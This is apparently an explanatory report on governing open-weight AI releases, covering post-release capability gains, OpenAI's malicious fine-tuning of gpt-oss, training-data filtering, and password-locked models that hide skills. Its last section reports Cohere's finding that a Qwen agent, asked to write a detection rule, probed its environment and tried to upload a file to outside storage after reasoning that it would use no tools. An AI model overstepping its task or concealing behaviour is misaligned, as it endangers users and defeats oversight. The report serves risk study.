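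They can also reply that the mere possibility of an unknown dangerous ability can't be enough to block a release, because no test can prove that a model has none. If it were enough, nobody could have published any model, including GPT-2. The same reasoning would count against hosted models, since users might exploit a new ability before the developer noticed it.

 

The reply works against someone who points only to a possibility, but it is much weaker against someone who names a threat, gives a reason to expect a model of that size and training to have the relevant ability, and asks the developer to test for it before publishing.

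### The moving baseline

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if a future model would add it "over and above" the risks from weights already widely released. This makes sense for a single decision, because blocking a model achieves little if people can download others just as dangerous. But each new release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next.

Suppose each of ten releases raises the risk of some harm by 5 percent over the one before. After all ten, the risk is about 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A regulator who intervenes when risk rises by 10 percent would never act if they measured each increase from the previous model. If they measured from the level before the first release, they would act at the second release, when the increase reaches 10.25 percent.

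If two companies are about to publish equally capable models, each can excuse its own release by saying that the other's makes it harmless.

Developers already make such comparisons. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI compared it with open-weight models that people could already download. That year, according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of the practices by law. Where no law applies, a developer can choose the baseline for judging its own model.

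The arithmetic leaves out what defenders do between releases. If they remove 4 percent of the risk after each release, ten releases raise the total risk by only about 8 percent. The benefits of the releases may also accumulate. The 5 percent figure is invented, since nobody can measure most of these risks so precisely.

The objection also applies more to NTIA's choice of baseline than to the framework. Kapoor and colleagues let the assessor choose the reference point, even a hypothetical one, so the assessor could use a fixed date. NTIA's sample scheme for weapons also partly avoids the problem, because it tracks how much education a person needs, regardless of what the previous model could do. NTIA added that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another.

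A fixed baseline doesn't show what blocking a particular model would achieve. In the example, blocking the tenth release would prevent only about 8 of the 63 percentage points, because the first nine models would still be in circulation. A regulator needs the moving baseline to see this effect and the fixed one to see that risk is building up.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, the outcome often depends on who has to provide it. NTIA wrote that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". Kapoor and colleagues say policymakers should consider further intervention once researchers have reduced the uncertainty and shown that the added risk is large enough to worry about. Both positions put the burden of proof on the people who want restrictions. Dario Amodei has called for the government to make safety reviews mandatory for both open and hosted models,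 which would put more of that burden on developers.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. The irreversibility of releasing weights is a reason to lean towards caution, since a developer who waits can still publish next year. But waiting also delays the real benefits of open weights.

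Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works inside. They also need a copy that stays the same so that others can repeat their experiments, and companies regularly retire hosted models. Outsiders who examine a model may find flaws that its developer missed, which reduces the ignorance that the governance argument depends on. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending confidential records to another company. Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral told CNN that companies can also use open models to build cyber defences suited to their own needs.

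Open weights also help smaller firms compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices, a cost that a start-up avoids by downloading them. Such firms can also decide how a model should behave instead of accepting one company's rules.

These benefits have limits. Some research requires the training data, which developers often keep private. A few companies own most of the computing power, so a market full of downloadable models may look more competitive than it is. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. In 2024 there was little firm evidence of added risk or added benefit, and anyone who demands such evidence for the risks should also demand it for the benefits.

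Before NTIA published its report, Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, observed that people facing this uncertainty tend to fall back on what they already care about most, whether that is innovation, safety or the power of large companies. A single rule about the burden of proof would decide the matter in advance in favour of one of those groups.

It makes more sense for the burden of proof to depend on how severe the harm could be. With phishing, the damage from each attack is limited and defenders can adapt, so it is fair to expect critics to show that a release makes the problem worse. With weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, proof might come only after an attack. Only the developer has the model before publication, so for those threats it should have to show that it looked hard for the ability to help with such weapons, or give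 the weights to someone who will.

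## Qwen2.5 and GLM-5: skills added after release

A developer who searches thoroughly for dangerous abilities before releasing a model can use only the methods and data available at the time, while people who download the model can also use any that appear later. In 2024 Alibaba released Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Early the next year, researchers in the United States made it much better at competition mathematics with 26 minutes of training.

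### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to reproduce the performance of o1, a hosted OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and an answer for each. To cut the collection to 1,000, they dropped badly formatted questions and any that Qwen2.5-32B or a smaller Qwen model could already solve. They drew most of the final set from the remaining questions, spreading it over 50 fields and favouring questions for which Gemini's reasoning was long.

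Fine-tuning on the 1,000 solutions took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that cost about $21. This excludes the cost of Gemini's answers, the trial runs and the researchers' time.

They also used a trick called budget forcing, which needs no training. A reasoning model produces a marker when it finishes reasoning and starts its answer. Software around the model can insert the marker early to force an answer, or block it and add the word "Wait" so the model keeps reasoning. In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" and gets three.

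| Percentage correct | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B before | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, for comparison | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, has only 30 problems, and the model went from 8 right to 17. Budget forcing accounts for two of the nine additional correct answers, which is too few to mean much, especially as Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change significantly between repeated runs. The gain on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, is more reliable because the model solved 45 more of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions, the model still scored well below o1-preview.

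More attempts with the original model would not have revealed this. The researchers let it try each problem up to 64 times and took its most common answer, but it still scored below the fine-tuned version. A week after publishing s1, they published s1.1. They had fine-tuned the same model on the same 1,000 questions, but with reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 instead of Gemini. Without budget forcing, s1.1 scored 50.0 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.7 percent for s1.

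Anyone who judged Qwen2.5-32B by its AIME score at release would have underestimated it by half. The added skill did not give the public a better model for mathematics than it could already download, because R1, which scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, also had public weights. Competition mathematics is also not dangerous.

### Three meanings of "hidden capability"

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 had already learned to reason during its original training on a vast amount of text, and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same model as its own work, more confidently treats the result as revealing an ability latent in the weights.

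Some evidence supports this. Training on all 59,029 solutions took 394 chip-hours and brought no clear improvement over training on the chosen 1,000. Only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions were correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from them. But 1,000 solutions picked at random raised the AIME score only to 36.7 percent, so the content of the examples mattered. The experiment can't cleanly distinguish drawing out an old skill from teaching a new one.

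People use "hidden capability" to mean three different things. A model may already have a skill that it shows only when given the right prompt. Someone may add a skill with a little fine-tuning. Or tools may supply it, as when a model that is poor at arithmetic gets a calculator. A careful developer can look for skills the model already has, but anticipating fine-tuning and tools means guessing what training data other people will have and what software they will write.

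### When fine-tuning recovers a concealed skill

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) studies skills that a model has but doesn't show. It defines a model as having a skill if some reasonable prompt makes it perform the task well. The prompt can't supply the skill itself, so it may ask the model to answer like a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, a model can have a skill that is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works.

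Researchers know of few natural examples, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Then they tried to recover the skill without using the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good worked example often restored most of the concealed performance in tasks that required long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred good examples. Training on examples from one subject also tended to restore performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

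When the example solutions came from a weak model, the locked model's performance stayed below its full level no matter how many examples the researchers used. They also tried rewarding the locked model for its own correct answers instead of giving it examples. This worked for code, but in mathematics the locked model was imitating such a bad mathematician that it produced few correct answers to reward.

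Half of the solutions used to train s1 were wrong, yet the training worked. A likely reason is that Gemini, which wrote them, was a strong model tackling very hard problems, so even a failed attempt could demonstrate good reasoning. The finding about poor examples matters most for skills beyond those of the testers, because then nobody can write good examples. Greenblatt and colleagues say this finding weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for weapons and cyber skills, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

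A password lock is simple, and natural gaps in performance may be harder to overcome. In a small experiment, toy models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked later. The method also does not measure skills that come from tools or that large amounts of further training could teach.

Sometimes a model scores low because it doesn't finish answering. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, often reached its token limit while still reasoning and never gave an answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning off and forced an answer within the same limit, accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points on AIME, 14.5 on a programming test and 56.2 on GPQA, without further training. A tester who marked the missing answers as wrong would have badly underestimated the model's abilities.

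The same work suggests that training can also take abilities away. After the researchers trained the model to answer within a short reasoning limit, forcing it to reason at length did not restore the improvement that extra reasoning had previously given. A tester who has only a derivative model may therefore miss what the base model can do.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing later additions to a model, the compute-equivalent gain. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. If an enhancement raises the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and a model without the enhancement would need compute *C′* to reach the higher score, the gain is *C′* / *C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised that score as much as training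 with five times the compute would have.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model trained with about 20 times as much compute. The fine-tuning therefore improved results on these tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it used only about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training.

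Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Some needed no fine-tuning but made each answer around 100 times more expensive to produce. That would be a serious expense for a company with millions of users, but somebody who needs a single answer would pay little.

The unit is rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other people's published results, which may favour tests where an enhancement does especially well. A huge gain can also mean only that extra training does little for the task in question. One estimate for a mathematics test was 1,200,000, and they themselves doubt figures of that size. A gain on one task is also weak evidence of gains on others, because an enhancement such as a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training usually helps with nearly everything.

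Their practical advice has held up better than the numbers. They recommend that testers use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound, since somebody may find a better enhancement later.

### GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, posted the weights of GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5 1*. It published GLM-5.1 within six months. The two share a base model but differ in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after the long first stage on general text.

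In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* (2026), the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo compared several open-weight models with Anthropic's hosted model Opus at finding software flaws. He first ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model read, write and run code. He then looked at whether they did better with a different harness, the software that gives a model tasks and tools and keeps track of its work. The open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 stood out by matching Opus throughout. Iozzo concluded that post-training mattered more than architecture.

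His sample was small, so "most of the gap" is a rough measure, and other programs might have produced a different ranking. A much larger test, CyberGym, supports the same conclusion about post-training. It consists of 1,507 tasks built around known flaws in real software. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that on 18 August 2026 the public leaderboard listed GLM-5 at 43.2 percent and GLM-5.1 at 68.7 percent, a difference of about 380 tasks. Zhipu submitted both scores itself and used Claude Code for both, so a change of harness doesn't explain the improvement. According to FriendliAI's *GLM 5*, a copy of the developer's model card, GLM-5 had a single run at each task, with a limit of 250 minutes.

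CyberGym scores still need careful reading, because the test has several levels that give the model different amounts of information about the flaw. According to noze, the same model can score five times higher with the most information than with the least.

GLM-5.1 shows how much the published weights of GLM-5 could still be improved. A tester who ran them with Claude Code in February and found 43.2 percent would have reported the score accurately, but it was far below what the same base model later reached. The case doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same for $21, because Zhipu is a large developer with its own training methods and the cost of GLM-5.1's post-training is unclear.

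### How much the harness can do

In *Finding zero days with any model* (APNIC, 2026), Niels Provos argues that the skill behind recent discoveries of old, serious flaws lies partly in the harness, the software that directs the model. He used his own workflow to reproduce some of those discoveries and find new flaws with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and with GLM-5.1. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow, so the "any model" in the title is an overstatement.

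The security company SRLabs got further with a small model. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, a Qwen model running entirely on a laptop examined a financial app and a voting app, and reported about as many findings as much larger models, including Opus 4.6. SRLabs says this worked "only with the right scaffolding", meaning the harness. The number of findings is a weak measure, though, since many could be false alarms.

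People can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes ten test scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a flaw without human help. DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.1 approached the scenarios differently, and together they matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The pair was allowed twice as much text as each model alone, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts. Either way, testing only one of the models would not have shown what the pair could do.

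Some evidence points the other way. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* discusses attempts to reproduce the discoveries of Anthropic's Mythos. In one test, several models failed to identify either of two flaws over repeated trials, and they mostly still failed after the researchers pointed them to the right part of the code. Weaker models had looked more capable on an easier flaw, a textbook type that probably appears many times in their training data.

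These results are compatible if a harness strengthens a skill the model already partly has but does little when the skill is missing. That would also explain why Provos's workflow succeeded with GLM-5.1 and failed with the smaller Qwen. If so, testers have more reason to worry about a model that solves some of the tasks in a plain harness than about one that solves none, even if both fall below the threshold for concern.

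### Judging models by their training compute

A release takes effect immediately, but the model can gain new skills years later. Some writers on AI safety therefore argue that officials should judge the spread of dangerous models by training compute rather than by the skills models have shown so far. On this view, a large enough model counts as a future risk even if current tests find no dangerous skills in it.

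Training compute has the advantage of not depending on the tester's skill. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of active weights times the number of training tokens, the short pieces into which developers divide text. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights but uses only 40 billion at a time, and its first stage of training covered 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. If somebody found an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on a task, GLM-5 would perform that task like a model trained with about 3.4 × 10²⁵ calculations. A rule based only on the original training would not account for this gain, so anyone setting a compute limit would have to leave room for it.

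Compute is also a crude measure. The two GLM models shared the first stage of training and so have the same compute estimate, yet one solves 43.2 percent of the CyberGym tasks and the other 68.7 percent. Compute can suggest that a model has room to improve, but not in which field or how soon. Newer models also tend to perform better with the same compute.

A further objection is that gains made after release have limits. Budget forcing stopped helping s1 after the researchers had blocked the end of its reasoning about six times, and blocking it too often sent the model into loops. Longer reasoning helps less with factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title from a study of 14 reasoning models. A model that never learned a fact can't produce it by thinking longer, and has to get it from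 a search engine or more training. Davidson and colleagues also expect diminishing returns from combining several enhancements on one task, though they found too little data to say where the limit is.

Gains also take money and expertise. Training s1 required a stronger model to learn from and a good method for choosing examples. People looking for software flaws have to sort real ones from noise. One search that noze describes produced 759 crashes across 60 software projects. Only 35 still occurred in the latest versions, and manual checks confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

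But expertise limits who can first make an improvement much more than it limits who can use it afterwards. Muennighoff and colleagues published their model, data and code, so anyone can now download the model without understanding how they chose the examples. Researchers are less likely to publish a model they have trained for harm, so published improvements matter most for general skills, such as reasoning and programming, that are useful for both good and bad purposes.

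A sensible rule would use both kinds of evidence. Regulators can use compute to decide which models to test thoroughly, and then include a margin in the test for later improvement. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer, and cite Anthropic's practice in 2023 of counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10 percent of attempts. If a regulator had, for example, set the threshold for restrictions at 60 percent on CyberGym, GLM-5 would have been well below it in February, and GLM-5.1 would have been above it by August. With a 20-point buffer, the restrictions would have applied to GLM-5 in February, but nobody could have known then that 20 points was enough.

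Davidson and colleagues note that a developer can use a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and steps in when someone finds a dangerous enhancement. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this, so its buffer has to be larger and right the first time. It can choose the buffer with less guesswork by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

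## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it trained private copies of the larger one to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cyber security. Wallace, Watkins and three colleagues, all of whom worked at OpenAI, describe this procedure in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and call it malicious fine-tuning.

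Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of the harm an open-weight model could do, because anyone can remove its refusals. The published version of gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, which was about 20 percent.

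### The imagined attacker

OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, set a threshold called High. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss past this threshold. The framework also covers AI that speeds up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left that out because gpt-oss was well short of High there and they didn't expect fine-tuning to raise it that far.

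They imagined an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is large even compared with the cost of training gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), or about $6.3 million at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for s1.

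The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They rewarded one version for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals almost to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they also trained the model to answer questions using a web browser and to spot mistakes in step-by-step instructions for laboratory experiments. For cyber security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver typically breaks into a flawed program to recover hidden text.

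OpenAI compared the results with those of its hosted model o3, which it had already judged to be below High. For biology, it also compared them with results from three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

### What the training achieved

| Test of the retrained gpt-oss | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
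| Hands-on biology knowledge, multiple choice | Above the 63 percent that marks the top fifth of experts, below their consensus score of 80 percent | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Above the estimated 20 percent | Lower | About equal to all three |
| Errors in published protocols | Below the median of 42 percent | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Below the 36.4 percent that marks the top fifth | Lower | Clearly higher |
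| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | No human scores | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | No human scores | Neither solved any unaided | Not compared |

On the multiple-choice test, Wallace and colleagues put the retrained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while the model card puts o3 first. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the card reports results for the final one. A difference this small means little. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, in which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with a browser.

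Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the security tasks, and the retrained model didn't try the browser 74 percent of the time. Most of its failures had general causes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

The model would have solved more challenges with more attempts. Wallace and colleagues modelled the share of professional challenges solved within *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*^α. This is the formula from the worked example of discovery, except that the exponent α allows for similar attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent, and if it is lower, each further attempt adds less. They estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker searching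 public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed in another organisation's network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might slightly increase the biological capability people could already download, but would not significantly advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

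### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI showed its method to SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. These reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

According to METR (2025), an earlier version of the test on published protocols had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed the test and reran every model. OpenAI also added training data on protocol errors, wrote the test with unpublished protocols so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data, and separated refusals from real failures. It declined to repeat all the tests with a harness that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little improvement.

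The finding that these models were below High depended a good deal on their weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, which the test on published protocols measures. Further training could improve that skill. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores in the other three biology tests but not in this one. OpenAI received a recommendation to drop the test from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problem-solving imperfectly, but kept it, replying that removing it would leave a major gap.

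METR also asked for clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI answered that it weighs test results together with threat models and safeguards. It later added that it sets thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can read the scores but cannot check whether they justify the conclusion.

The review had other limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication and had one reference to a confidential draft removed. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the model was a good idea. METR counted 8 of its own 17 recommendations as implemented, while OpenAI counted 9. Even so, the review corrected a faulty test in time for OpenAI's decision, which a review after the model's release could not have done.

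### What a worst-case test can establish

The result shows the minimum capability that someone with OpenAI's skill and budget could have given gpt-oss with the tools of mid-2025. Few attackers could have trained it as well as OpenAI did, so the test removed much, but not all, of the developer's ignorance about these two dangers.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they gave the model only basic tools. They tried a few stronger methods on the security tasks, and none added more than four points. But a better harness might correct many of the model's failures, such as poor time management, and the later results with GLM-5.1 show how much a harness can matter.

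Their description of the attacker covers skill, data and money, but sets no time limit. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the attacker before they test, and lists available time as one of six attributes to define. Time matters most for published weights, because an attacker can keep them indefinitely.

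METR points to another case that the test left out. A biology start-up might heavily retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish the result, which others could then develop further. Such a company could have more money and better biological data than the attacker OpenAI imagined. The test also didn't cover dangers outside the two chosen fields.

The problem of a changing baseline, discussed earlier, also affects the comparison with other open-weight models, and here the change happened during the tests. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out while OpenAI was still testing, and both proved competitive with the retrained model. The same model would have looked like a bigger advance if OpenAI had finished before those releases.

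The comparison probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't retrain the rival open-weight models to be dangerous and so underestimated what people could already do with them. But Wallace and colleagues accept that risk can build up over a series of releases, so they want developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. They expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer whose model fails the test would have to withhold it or find a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

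### Leaving dangerous material out

Researchers have tried to add such safeguards to finished models. Tamper-resistant training changes a model so that later fine-tuning can't easily restore a harmful ability. Papers on these methods often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the models, resistance lasts for several hundred steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) at best. More resistant methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The training probably holds up poorly because it hides knowledge without removing it. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly used a little fine-tuning to restore abilities hidden behind a password.

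A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the material. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss by filtering out text on hazardous biology and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues checked whether the halving mattered by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models performed about equally well in biology, so the cut seems to have achieved little.

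O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, went further. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how they filtered the text. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program checked every document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in, which let about 92 percent through cheaply.
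2. A small classifier, itself a language model, read the flagged documents and rescued those that looked harmless.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

The researchers measured what the models knew with public multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

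O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The models resisted throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best tamper-resistant training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the tamper-resistant training. Filtering should therefore hold up better than tamper-resistant training when well-meaning users adapt a model.

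However, the attack cost only about $100 (roughly 17 hours on two chips at $3 per chip-hour), and the attacker OpenAI imagined could spend at least ten thousand times as much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The harmless biology documents they used came from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material could require much rarer expertise.

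Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put each paper's abstract in the prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a type of tamper-resistant training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no defence, alone or combined with others, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

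They reply that a person who can find the right document could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is fair for a single fact, but less convincing when the hard part is knowing which papers to look for or combining many of them. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of whether a large model trained on a subject searches it better than one that wasn't.

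The filtered models were also small and weak for their size, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. Larger models can learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filtering. The contrast with gpt-oss suggests that the amount of filtering matters, since halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything that looked relevant. Few developers say how much they filter, which makes it hard to compare their results.

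### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber security

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training text works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of it, but works poorly for general tendencies, such as abusive language, that don't depend on exact facts. Facts about particular pathogens are the kind of knowledge a developer can remove. A model without them can still write, program and do mathematics, so most customers wouldn't notice the gap, though some biologists would.

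An attacker looking for software flaws has to read code closely, work out how a program will handle unexpected input, and try things until one works. Programmers use the same skills to prevent and fix flaws. A developer could filter hacking guides out of a model's training data, but removing everything that teaches the underlying skills would also remove much of the programming material, and few people would want the resulting model.

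Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. The gpt-oss tests give some reason to doubt that it can. If a model fails at attacks mainly because it manages its time badly and gives up too early, then training it to be a better assistant for ordinary programming will also make it a better attacker, even if the training includes no hacking material. Filtering may give developers more time in biology, but in cyber security they will probably have to rely more on testing and on how quickly defenders can repair software.

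### Who else has published such tests

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. They found that most technical reports on such models included no tests of modified versions. By their account, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had published nothing comparable for the models in OpenAI's comparison. The survey centres on releases from 2025, so it does not show what developers have done with their 2026 models.

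Developers have weak incentives to run the test. It takes expertise and money, and it may show that they shouldn't publish, while a competitor who skips it can publish anyway. Casper and colleagues add that, without common tests of modified models, developers may be tempted to use superficial safeguards that look good in an ordinary evaluation. If a developer doesn't run the test, outsiders can do so after release, when the results may still help defenders prepare.

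## Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-R1: hidden behaviour in downloaded models

Outsiders who test a published model sometimes find behaviour they weren't looking for. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a post dated 26 October 2026, describes one case. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own AI models, was testing one of Alibaba's newest open-weight models on cyber security when the model tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing.

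The tests described so far measure skills, such as solving mathematics problems or spotting errors in laboratory instructions. Cohere instead found that the model did something nobody had asked it to do. A model with no dangerous skills can still behave in a way that harms the person running it.

### What happened in Cohere's test

The model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out in August 2026. By late October, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

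Cohere was using a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Qwen3.8 was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026), it instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a file to Alibaba's cloud storage. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

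The file contained only a short test string, and Cohere's test environment had no outside connection, so no data got out. Cohere warned that the request would have gone through on an ordinary developer's laptop.

The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere calculated that a service handling ten million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such calls. If each call independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing the behaviour, a tester who makes 10,000 calls has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For a 95 percent chance, the tester needs about 300,000 calls, and a person or program has to check what the model did in each one.

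Cohere then looked for the cause by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's output and letting the model continue. It supplied the beginning of the model's own network command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23 to 36 percent of them, the command targeted an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share containing hosts on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent.

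These percentages are little evidence of how often the model does such things unprompted. A command that saves a download needs an address to download from, so a model that has seen many such commands will supply one. If both pairs of figures are shares of all continuations, watchlisted hosts made up about an eighth of the addresses before the change and a quarter after it. That is a much smaller increase than the one from 0.5 to 23 percent.

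### Design, accident or training data

Cohere says it can't tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, according to Cornelißen.

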